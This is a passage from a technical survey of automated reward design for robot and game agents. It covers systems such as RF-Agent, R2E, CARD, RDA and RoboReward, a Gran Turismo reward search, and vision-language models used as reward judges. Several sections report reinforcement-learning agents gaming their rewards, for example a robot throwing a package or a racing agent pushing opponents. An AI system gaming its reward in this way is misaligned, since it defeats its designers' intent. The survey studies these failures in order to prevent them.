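| Visits (parent: 24) | 16 | 8 |
| Square-root term | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Model's rating *v* | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After softmax | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| UCT | 1.11 | 1.15 |

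The search moves to B, although A has the higher value. Without the model's rating, A would total 0.99 and B 0.97, so the search would move to A. It would also move to A if the rating were included but λ were lowered to 0.1, with totals of 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B.

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent against Eureka and the automatic version of REvolve on 17 simulated tasks, giving every method the same number of rewards to try. For seven of the tasks, with 80 rewards per task, they report average scores on the scale used in Eureka's tests, where the human-written reward scores 1. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent scored 1.70, REvolve 0.67 and Eureka 0.63. With the stronger GPT-4o, RF-Agent scored 2.68, REvolve 2.03 and Eureka 2.00.

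One task inflates these averages. The human-written reward for opening a cabinet barely beats the sparse one (0.11 against 0.04), so any success there produces a huge normalized score, and these averages have no cap like the one Ma and colleagues used. Without that task, RF-Agent still leads Eureka on average, by about 1.25 to 0.83 with the small model but only 1.34 to 1.19 with the large one.

The other ten tasks involve two robot hands, and each method could try 512 rewards written by GPT-4o-mini. On three of these tasks, including stacking blocks and unscrewing a bottle cap, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the success rate of the human-written reward, while RF-Agent roughly matched it. For a task in which one hand throws an object to the other, the best reward was derived partly from weak ones, which supports the objection to discarding weak rewards. Training takes most of the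 time, about 40 hours per two-handed task on four graphics processors. The longer prompts are cheap by comparison, since a search on a running task cost $0.32 in model fees, against $0.18 for Eureka.

### Dividing the search into roles

*REvolve* and *RF-Agent* both leave the balance between new ideas and refinement largely to a formula or a random draw. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets this balance by a schedule. After a first round of 16 unrestricted rewards, the system keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and prompts the model in three roles. The Explorer prompt shows the model the best reward and another from the pool, and asks for terms unlike those in either. The Guardian prompt shows it only the best reward and asks for cautious repairs, such as smoothing or rescaling a term. The Evolver prompt asks it to combine two rewards from the pool. In the second round,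 the Explorer writes 12 rewards and the other roles write two each. By the fifth, the Explorer writes none and the others write eight each.

The roles produce different rewards. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards averaged 4.9 with a wide spread, while the Evolver's averaged 17.7 and the Guardian's 18.8. On a pot-lifting task, every reward in the first round scored zero. An Explorer reward then produced the first successes, a Guardian revision improved it greatly, and the Evolver wrote the winning reward.

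Chang and colleagues compared R²E with the earlier systems on 14 tasks, using the model Qwen3-Max for every system. On the six tasks with normalized scores, R²E averaged 2.49, RF-Agent 2.15 and Eureka 1.46. The cabinet task inflates these averages too, and without it they are about 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13. R²E also had the highest success rate on all eight two-handed tasks. With half its usual number of rewards, R²E roughly equalled Eureka on the running task and beat it on the hand task.

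Their experiments also show that keeping too many rewards can hurt the search. When the pool held 16 rewards instead of five, the score on the running task fell from 7.26 to 3.84. The system makes only 16 new rewards per round, and with a larger pool, more of them are based on poor ones.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward terms instead of whole functions. Each term has a name, a description and a record of how closely its value followed the benchmark score during training. The system builds rewards from the most promising terms, and if every reward in a round does clearly worse than the best so far, it returns to the previous pool. Across 17 tasks, Liu and colleagues report gains of 25.2% for locomotion and 6.6% for manipulation over strong baselines.

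### Judging a reward before training on it

These searches use the training budget more efficiently, but they still train a policy on every reward whose code runs. Three other systems try to reduce this training by ruling out bad rewards or bad terms beforehand.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, do this with stored rollouts. Their system, CARD, trains a policy on its first reward and keeps the recorded successes and failures. It then applies each revised reward to these recordings. Ideally, every success *τ*⁺ should earn more per step than every failure *τ*⁻:

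$$\min_{\tau^+} \frac{1}{|\tau^+|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau^-} \frac{1}{|\tau^-|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

In practice, CARD accepts a reward if more than 80% of the comparisons are correct. Otherwise it skips training and shows the model an example of the wrong ordering. Dividing by the length |*τ*| is necessary because many episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds, so a failed episode can collect more reward by lasting longer.

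The check takes little compute, but a poor reward can pass it. A sparse reward for success passes perfectly, even if an agent can learn little from it. Dividing the return by episode length can also hide reward hacking. In the earlier cube task where the episode ends at the lift, the hovering arm has a return of about 100 over 1,000 steps, or 0.10 per step. An arm that lifts the cube at step 50, after averaging 0.5 per step on the way, has a return of about 21, or 0.42 per step. The lift ranks higher, so the reward passes the check, but training will favour hovering.

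CARD's policies were still comparable to or better than those trained on expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks. CARD used 14,182 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, compared with 662,883 for Eureka. Most of that difference comes from calling the model less often rather than from the check. CARD writes one reward at a time and revises it twice, which takes three calls, while Eureka makes 96.

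*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has the model write a batch of rewards, then counts how many contain each term. The system treats rare terms as uncertain, since a term that appears in most of the batch is probably standard for the task. It drops rewards whose terms duplicate another's, then tunes the weights of the rest by Bayesian optimization, a method that fits a statistical model to the weights tried so far and picks the next ones by expected improvement. Rewards with uncertain terms get more tuning runs, because a rare term may be a mistake or a discovery.

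The tuning responds to a weakness Yang and colleagues found in Eureka. On 23% of one group of tasks, Eureka's rewards got worse during the search, and in three quarters of those cases DeepSeek-V3, the model revising the rewards, had changed only their weights. Over 35 tasks, the new system needed 52.4% of Eureka's training runs and 46.6% of its model calls to reach its best performance. It needed 33% of Eureka's training runs on six single-arm tasks but 72% on the 20 two-handed ones. With equal numbers of training runs, it raised the success rate on the two-handed tasks from 0.47 to 0.68.

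In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) try to learn from other tasks which reward terms are worth including. On 14 two-handed tasks, they varied the weights of the terms, trained policies with the resulting rewards and recorded how the benchmark score changed. From these records they built a graph of which quantities affect which others and, eventually, the score. For a new task, the language model receives the graph as a list and must give a weight of zero to any term with no path to the score. In a scissors task, for instance, a model without this guidance rewarded the agent for having the scissors open, and the agent learned to hold them slightly open without finishing the task.

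In the same study, 21.2% of Eureka's rewards produced no learning and another 10.4% led to reward hacking, so nearly a third of its training runs used rewards with such faults. On six unseen tasks, the graph-guided rewards reached an average success rate of 0.85 without any rounds of revision. Eureka needed four rounds, each taking about an hour on eight graphics processors, and the uncertainty-aware system needed between one and four. When the researchers replaced the learned graph with one that the language model had guessed from the task description, the average fell to 0.09. The graph's useful knowledge therefore came from experiments on the 14 earlier tasks, which the count of rounds doesn't include. The method also still trains policies on a batch of 16 rewards for each new task.

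### Looking ahead over rewards

RF-Agent uses tree search, a planning method, to explore edits to a reward function's code rather than actions the robot could take. In chess, the branches of the tree are moves the program could make, so comparing branches means comparing courses of play. A path through RF-Agent's tree might add a distance term, then halve a weight, then borrow a velocity term, and the robot never carries out that sequence.

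Different branches can also lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward value leaves the best policy unchanged, but the search would store the two versions as separate nodes and count both as exploration. R²E's Explorer has the same limitation, because its prompt asks for unfamiliar reward terms but the system never checks whether the robot moves in an unfamiliar way. If one parent rewards gripping the cube from above and the other rewards tipping it against the wall, crossover can produce a child with terms from both, which may reward conflicting arm movements.

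The model's own rating in RF-Agent comes closest to an estimate of feasibility. Gao and colleagues describe it as the likelihood that a reward will produce an expert-level policy. As the worked example shows, the rating can change what the search does next. But the model rates a reward after the system has trained on it, and it does so by comparing the reward with one imagined strategy. If the model imagines a grip from above, a reward for tipping the cube will get a low rating even if tipping is easier to learn.

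*MLREF* goes a little further in listing options. Before writing any reward terms, its model considers the task and looks for "non-obvious strategies worth exploring". But the system doesn't choose among these strategies or estimate how likely each is to work, and its weights apply to reward terms rather than strategies.

The screening methods make predictions before training, when a planner would need them. CARD predicts whether a reward will rank successes above failures, and the causal graph predicts whether a term matters to the score. Neither estimates how likely this arm is to learn to tip the cube within its training budget. A reward for tipping and a reward for gripping could both pass, and the system would still have to train with both to find out which one works.

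## RDA and Gran Turismo: revising reward code after watching the agent

A search that keeps the reward with the best benchmark score can select only for what the score measures. In one task from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot, the robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The success check tests only whether the package is less than 10 centimetres from the target, so a robot that throws the package can pass too. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka on this task for *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, and the robot learned to throw the package.

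### When a success rate is not enough

Suppose a search has produced two policies for the package task, one that throws and one that pushes. The numbers here are invented, and the last five rows come from someone who has watched the videos.

| | Thrower | Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Walks to the package | 1 | 1 |
| Stands behind it | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps both hands on it | 0 | 1 |
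| Pushes it smoothly to the target | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of the four steps | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Eureka would keep the throwing policy. Its reward-term statistics would show the problem only if the model had happened to write a term for something like hand contact.

Motor racing has no adequate score to use as a reward, because stewards judge sportsmanship from replays and their decisions depend heavily on context. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how engineers tried to write this judgement into the reward for GT Sophy, an agent that races in the video game Gran Turismo. When the penalties for collisions were very large, the agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. When the engineers penalized only the collisions it had caused, it hit other cars in ways their rules didn't cover. A week before its first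 public race, in 2021, it was still pushing opponents out of the way. The engineers settled on a small penalty for any contact plus larger ones for clear offences. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the whole reward has eight components and took years to design.

### How RDA judges a rollout

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) ranks candidate rewards based on evaluations from GPT-5, a vision-language model (VLM) that takes both images and text as input. GPT-5 also writes the rewards.

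GPT-5 first reads the instruction and the environment's code, looks at a picture of the scene, and divides the task into subtasks. A simple task has about five and a long one about ten. For the package task, it listed seven, from standing upright to stopping the package at the target. It then writes four candidate rewards for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid one. Each is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks, plus a large bonus for success.

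RDA trains a policy on every candidate and records three rollouts of each. GPT-5 receives frames from a rollout along with the values of the reward terms, and gives each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written reason. A candidate's score is the average over its *K* rollouts and *J* subtasks:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{k,j}$$

In one early rollout, the robot crouched and pushed the package with its torso. GPT-5 scored the seven subtasks 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.64.

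The candidate with the highest score becomes the basis for the next round. Before revising the reward, GPT-5 may reword one subtask. Here it changed the third, which had asked for both hands on the rear of the package, to require flat palms and continuous contact. The new reward then multiplied the payments for moving the package by

$$c = \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

where each *c* on the right runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well that hand is placed. If the reward used the average of the two hands, a robot with one perfectly placed hand would still collect half the payment. With the minimum it collects nothing until the second hand is in place. RDA runs five such rounds.

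In this example, GPT-5 judged the hands using both the pictures and the values of the hand-contact term, which were 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. Its evidence therefore came partly from a well-chosen reward term.

GPT-5 also noticed that the package stopped just short of the target and stayed there until the episode ran out, and it blamed imprecise placement. The reward code suggests another cause, the one that made the arm hover in the earlier cube task. Success ends the episode and pays a bonus of 8, whereas a robot that waits beside the target for, say, 0.8 per step has a return of about 40 at RDA's discount factor of 0.98. Watching the video would show the waiting but not the arithmetic behind it. (The final policies did reach the target.)

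RDA never uses the benchmark score to rank candidates, so *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* classifies it as unsupervised. But GPT-5 can read the code of the success check, and the reward functions it writes can call that check to award the bonus.

### What RDA's experiments found

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four HumanoidBench tasks. They gave Eureka the same model, instructions and training budget as RDA, and also trained policies on the benchmarks' own dense and sparse rewards. They had GPT-4.1 watch videos of each policy and rate how well it followed its instruction from 1 to 5. They collected 60 ratings per task and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, which gave a measure they call the alignment rate.

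| | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On the package task, RDA and Eureka scored similarly on success (1.00 and 0.95), but RDA scored much higher on alignment (0.67 and 0.29). RDA's policies were already delivering the package early in the search, when their alignment was only about 0.30, and the later rounds improved how they delivered it.

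Visual feedback can also help an agent learn a task it would otherwise fail. In a task where a robot arm has to plug in a charger, the arm learned to hold the charger still in front of the socket because the reward for getting closer had levelled off. GPT-5 described this behaviour, reworded the fourth subtask to require contact with the opening, and added a reward term that rises sharply over the last centimetre. RDA reached a success rate of 0.67 on this task, while every other method scored zero. RDA also reached 0.67 on two other tabletop tasks, stacking cubes and inserting a peg, but Eureka reached about 1.00 on both.

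The alignment figures are somewhat doubtful. In the basketball task, where the robot has to catch a ball and throw it into the basket, RDA's policies have a perfect alignment rate and a success rate of zero. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching discouraged the robot from throwing, so GPT-4.1 apparently rated the behaviour as fully aligned even though the robot never scored. Without this task, RDA's lead in humanoid alignment shrinks from 0.70 against 0.47 to 0.60 against 0.46. The measure also favours RDA, because RDA selects rewards using a VLM's assessment of the behaviour and Eureka doesn't. The final judge was GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-5, which reduces this bias, but no people rated the videos. VLMs are still weak at such judgements. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), the best of four models correctly classified the outcomes of robot rollouts only 52% of the time on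 average.

Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and package tasks. Continuing training from the best earlier policy raised average alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the analysis of rollouts raised it to 0.82, and adding the subtask list raised it to 0.84. They credit the list with raising success from 0.83 to 1.00, but in their main results the complete system averages about 0.83 on the same two tasks. The list may therefore have contributed little, and the analysis of rollouts clearly mattered more.

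A similar loop works for bodies with muscles. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a VLM compared each new video with the best one so far and criticized the better one, then a language model revised the reward. The main test body, which has 700 simulated muscles, walked farther in ten seconds with these rewards than with Eureka's on flat, sloped and rough ground, though slightly less far than with a hand-written reward.

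### Racing without a benchmark score

RDA can score a rollout against a list of steps because a package delivery has steps. A race is harder to divide into steps, and it is easier to judge which of two drivers did better than to score either one. Michel Ma, Kaushik Subramanian and colleagues (2025), a different team from Eureka's, built the system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* around such comparisons. They gave it one deliberately vague instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

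GPT-4o receives this instruction and a commented list of the variables available in the game, but no code for the game's physics. It describes a set of reward components in English, such as progress along the track or a penalty for leaving it, then writes the code and chooses a weight for each component. It produces ten reward functions per round, and the system trains agents on five of them.

A filter chooses the five. It uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, a measure from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues' *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). The system stores earlier judgements of which of two recorded drives was better, and checks how often a new reward gives the preferred drive the higher average reward per step. If it agrees with *P* of *D* judgements, its coefficient is

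$$\sigma = \frac{2P - D}{D}$$

A reward that agrees with seven judgements out of ten scores 0.4, and one that agrees only by chance scores about 0. This resembles CARD's check on stored successes and failures, but it needs no definition of success. Michel Ma and colleagues found that it took about 100 judgements for the coefficient to predict the preferred agent comfortably better than chance. Each round adds ten, so the filter had only 30 in the fourth and last round, and they concluded that it probably helped little.

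Once the five agents are trained, the system compares every pair. It takes up to three minutes of driving from each agent and cuts it into 15-second clips. GPT-4.1 receives one clip from each agent in the pair, along with the game's data for every frame, and describes and compares the driving. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent; ties are not allowed. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the ten choices into a ranking. A person watches the top agent and writes comments, which go into the next prompt with that agent's reward and training figures.

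To check the system's choices, the researchers had ten people who knew the game label pairs of drives. Two people agreed with each other 79% of the time, and the system agreed with people 74% of the time. Its agreement was 71% with the game's data but no video, and 63% with video alone. Most of the information it used therefore came from the game's data, as with the hand-contact values in RDA.

### How the racing agents compared with GT Sophy

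The researchers ran the search ten times, on one track with one car. They retrained agents on each final reward for five times as long as during the search, then entered them in four-lap races, starting last behind 19 cars controlled by the game. Any agent that spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents counted as finishing last. The researchers also tried two other versions of the search. One produced only one reward per round, as in Text2Reward, and the other used comments written by a language model instead of a person.

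| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Runs with a better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance from the first car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from the first car, and an expert player with over 25 years' experience in the series averaged 549. Four rounds of automatic search can produce a reward that beats the result of years of work, at least on this track, although most runs didn't. The conduct limits are a rough stand-in for sportsmanship because they measure contact but not who was to blame, which GT Sophy's engineers had also struggled to judge. The limits also favour GT Sophy because its own agents were used to set them.

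The last column shows how much the person contributes. Without human comments, the system could still find a reward that produced fast agents, but seven of its ten final agents broke the limits. The VLM was good enough to choose among five agents, but its own comments were a poor replacement for a person's comments in steering the search toward clean racing.

### One plan at a time

GPT-5 writes RDA's list of subtasks before any training. The list is a plan in the everyday sense, but RDA has only one at a time. All eight candidates for the package share the same seven subtasks, and each round of revision can change only one subtask and cannot change how many there are. In another humanoid task, opening a door and walking through it, RDA's success rate was zero after five rounds, and it had no second plan to switch to.

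The lists also leave little room for choice because the instructions already specify so much. HumanoidBench has no instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid ones and decided that the robot should push with its hands. Leaning on the package with the torso is a different strategy, and it worked, but RDA rejected it because it broke the instruction. RDA did not estimate whether pushing by hand was easier to learn or more likely to succeed.

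The Gran Turismo system does compare ways of driving, but only after it has trained the agents. One agent may brake early and stay clear of traffic while another forces its way through, and the model chooses between them based on how they drive. The filter runs earlier but, like CARD's check, it rates reward functions rather than ways of driving.

The agents it compares may not differ much in strategy either. All 200 reward functions that the researchers analysed contained terms for progress, collisions and staying on the track. When the researchers retuned the weights to imitate the best reward, the correlation with it rose on average to nearly 1, so the candidates were largely different weightings of the same ideas. People had asked for the most unusual driving, which was racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. The system produced an agent for each in a single run. Its prompts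 don't cover the strategic choice between overtaking at a hairpin and waiting for the straight, which each agent learns to make during training.

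## RoboReward and its predecessors: computing rewards from images and video

In RDA and the Gran Turismo system, a vision-language model evaluates the trained agents to guide the next revision of the reward code, but the code still computes the reward during training. In other systems, a model replaces the reward code, converting a camera image or video of the attempt directly into a numerical reward. This suits tasks like folding a cloth, where a programmer would have to track many points on the fabric. It also suits real robots, where no simulator provides the position of every object.

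### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

The simplest version relies on CLIP, a 2021 model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training pulls the embedding of a picture toward that of its caption and away from those of other captions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the match between the two as a reward. If *u* is the embedding of the task sentence and *v* is the embedding of the current picture, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

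$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Dividing by the lengths of *u* and *v* makes the reward depend only on their directions. If embeddings had only two numbers and the sentence's embedding were (0.6, 0.8), a picture with embedding (0.8, 0.6) would get a reward of 0.96, and a picture with embedding (1, 0) would get 0.60.

A simulated humanoid given only sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" learned five of eight poses, including the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate on each. One of the researchers judged 100 rollouts per pose. The humanoid put its hands on its hips in 64% of rollouts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round.

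The method's success depended heavily on how the scene looked. With the simulator's default graphics, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. The method also depended on model size, since all three smaller versions of CLIP tested had a success rate of zero.

MineCLIP, which Fan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *MineDojo* (2022), compares a sentence describing the task with a short video clip, because a single image can't show whether a Minecraft player is walking toward a cow or away from it. They trained it on YouTube videos of Minecraft and the words spoken in them. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that this requires a lot of data from one environment, while their own method uses CLIP without further training.

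### Asking which picture is better

Similarity scores are noisy, and so are a VLM's ratings of a picture on a scale from 0 to 1. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has the VLM compare pictures instead. The VLM receives the goal and two pictures from the agent's training, describes how well each achieves the goal, and picks the better one or reports no clear difference. The system discards the undecided pairs and uses the rest to train a small neural network *r*, which takes one picture and returns a reward.

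The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, with each picture's strength set to *e* raised to its reward. The probability that picture 1 beats picture 0, and the loss that training minimizes, are

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{r(1)}}{e^{r(0)} + e^{r(1)}} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{other})\big]$$

Suppose the network gives picture 0 a reward of 0.2 and picture 1 a reward of 0.5. It predicts a 0.57 probability that the VLM chose picture 1. The loss is 0.55 if the VLM chose picture 1 and 0.85 if it chose picture 0. In the second case, training pushes the two rewards toward the opposite order.

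The agent trains on the current reward while the system stores images of its behaviour. Periodically, the system draws new pairs of these images, queries the VLM about them, retrains the network and recalculates the rewards for all past experience.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. It beat CLIP similarity and direct VLM scores on all seven. On six, it matched or beat a version that took its preferences from the benchmark's hand-written reward. The method beat that version at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the hand-written reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require. Direct scoring failed badly on the drawer task, probably because the VLM gave nearly every picture a zero and the reward network learned to do the same.

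### Reward code or preferences

Comparing pictures requires much less information than writing reward code. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches, along with direct scores and embedding similarity, on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and robot manipulation. Only the preferences obtained from comparisons produced useful rewards in all four settings, and embedding similarity did worst overall.

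For the manipulation tasks, they also varied what the code-writing model knew:

| Method | Model | Extra information | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between images | PaliGemma | None | 72% |
| Code, from images | GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| Code, from images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstrations | 79% |
| Code, from the robot's state | GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| Code, from the robot's state | GPT-4o | Background on the environment's functions | 76% |
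| Code, from the robot's state | Llama 3 70B | Background on the environment's functions | 10% |

The three high figures differ by no more than their margins of error, so with enough information a strong model's code worked as well as the preferences of PaliGemma, a much smaller model. Eureka supplies this kind of information by showing GPT-4 the environment's source code. The comparison doesn't include Eureka's repeated search, which might have improved the code further.

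Preferences also fail when the model doesn't understand the images. On the sweeping task, PaliGemma's preferences gave the agent a success rate of only 15%. The agent's success rate rose considerably after Klissarov and colleagues trained PaliGemma on about 100 images of the task captioned by GPT-4o.

### Paying the agent for predictable video

A video of the task done well can take the place of a description. VIPER, which Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues described in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), first trains a model to predict the next frame in videos of expert behaviour. The videos don't need to include the expert's actions. The agent's reward is then the log-probability that this model gives to the frame the agent actually produces:

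$$r_t = \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If the experts in the videos always reach for the cube from above, the model predicts that the arm will come down from above, and an arm that does so gets a higher reward than one that wanders off. A motionless scene is also easy to predict, so an agent might get a good reward by doing very little. To discourage this, VIPER adds a bonus for exploration. With the combined reward, agents reached expert level on many simulated control tasks and Atari games.

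Later systems replaced VIPER's predictor with diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. *Diffusion Reward* (2023) has such a model generate several continuations of the agent's video and gives a higher reward when they are more alike, because the model's predictions vary less for expert-like behaviour. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, also cite a 2025 method that derives dense rewards from a text-to-video model. They instead trained a VLM to grade attempts.

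### RoboReward and the shortage of failures

A model that grades attempts has to recognize failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) explained that a model trained on successes learns to tell closing a drawer from opening one, but may not notice that a drawer is still slightly open. They collected videos of robots failing, grouped similar failures together, and had the model learn a separate text prompt for each group.

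Lee and colleagues (not the group behind RDA) instead made examples of failure from videos of successful attempts, in two ways. First, they paired a video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot shows success at that task, but only partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and failure at "clean the pot on the stove". Second, they kept the original instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot stops partway. A language model wrote the new instructions, and a VLM checked every example and rejected those whose score didn't fit.

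Each example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), based only on the final state. The training set has 45,072 examples from many kinds of robot and includes real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts at everyday tasks. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on this set, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

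The researchers then tested 22 models on another 2,831 examples that people had checked, measuring the average distance between each model's score and the correct one. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, at 0.665 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini had 0.691, GPT-5 had 0.811, and Qwen3-VL 8B without the special training had 0.892. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so the ranking may look different today. Errors varied widely between datasets. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

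Most of the improvement came from the artificial failures. Without them, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075.

Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether a reward model's accuracy on recorded videos matters for learning. They trained separate reward models on three manipulation tasks. More accurate models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Agents also learned much faster from a model that scored progress than from one that judged only success or failure.

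They then used RoboReward 8B on a real robot arm, with two tasks that were not in its training data. The arm started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and received one reward at the end of each attempt. The success rates come from 20 trials per task:

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Drawer pulled open |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
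| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics. Its error on the benchmark was 0.906, not much higher than RoboReward's, but the robot learned much less from its rewards.

### Large Reward Models

RoboReward gives one score per attempt, which gives the agent little information about which moment went wrong. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models that score single frames. One estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, another judges whether the task is complete, and a third picks which of two frames is closer to the goal.

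Their training data come from 24 sources: 20 sets of real-robot videos, two of people handling objects and two from simulators. The system takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labels them by elapsed time, so a frame 30% of the way through counts as 0.3 progress. This requires no manual labelling, but time is a crude measure of progress, because a robot that pauses for a third of the video still seems to advance. The videos also show successful or exemplary behaviour, so the training data include early stages of a task but no failed attempts.

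Both models are only modestly accurate. The progress model came within 0.2 of the label on 51% of frames, compared with 42% for the same Qwen3-VL model before training. The completion model was right 69% of the time, the same as before training.

Wu and colleagues used these rewards to improve a policy on simulated tasks that the reward models had not seen:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
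| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Progress model | 58.9% |
| Completion model | 57.0% |
| Comparison model | 56.6% |
| All three added together | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL progress scores, untrained | 54.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |

The progress model's reward did best among those computed only from images. But each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied by two or three percentage points between evaluations, so a gain of 3.3 points is weak evidence. The comparison also disadvantages RoboReward, which was trained to grade finished attempts but here had to provide a reward every ten steps.

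On two real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress model to select training examples instead of running reinforcement learning. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, duplicated the high-scoring ones, dropped the low-scoring ones and trained the policy to imitate the resulting set. Success rose on all four tasks, from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue out of a box. When Qwen3-VL selected the examples without the progress model's special training, success reached 95% on the tissue but fell to 18% on the drawer. The special training therefore mainly made the scores more dependable across tasks.

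### What the camera can't see

A robot arm often blocks the camera's view of the object it is handling. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their rigid-object tasks by making the simulated robot transparent, and they suggest editing the robot out of real images. Wu and colleagues score each real attempt by the average of its three best frames, because the object may be hidden in the last frame.

*Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses earlier observations to judge progress. At the start of an episode, a VLM lists the subgoals and judges which are already complete. A separate program then tracks the objects, and a particle filter maintains 100 guesses about the status of each subgoal. The filter favours guesses that fit the objects' positions and changes them gradually, so a cube briefly hidden behind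 the arm doesn't count as lost. On a task of sorting cubes into bowls, this method judged subgoals correctly 95% of the time, compared with 69% when the same VLM judged each step independently.

Memory doesn't help with things a camera can't directly show, such as how hard the fingers are squeezing, how heavy a box is or whether a screw is tight. Wang and colleagues limit their method to tasks in which success is visible. A reward based on a single frame also misses speed and anything that happened earlier. Klissarov and colleagues found that NetHack agents trained to explore did much better when the model compared sequences of observations. To account for forces, the judge could also be given sensor readings, much as RDA gives GPT-5 the values of the reward terms.

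### False positives

Lee and colleagues looked at individual mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one video, the gripper slipped to the side of the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, the model wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. It seems to have described what usually happens instead of what the video showed. In another video, the arm held the toy monkey above the towel without clearly putting it down, and the model again gave 5. Training on such scores does little to teach an arm to release the toy, which may partly explain why success on that task rose only from 5% to 10%.

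Even rare mistakes can dominate the reward early in training. Suppose that 10 of an agent's first 1,000 attempts succeed, and that the reward model passes all of them but also 5% of the failures. About 50 failures are then rewarded, which is five out of every six rewards. If many of these failures look alike, such as a monkey hovering over a towel, the agent will learn to hover. The reward model will then pass well over 5% of failures, because training produces more of the attempts that it wrongly passes.

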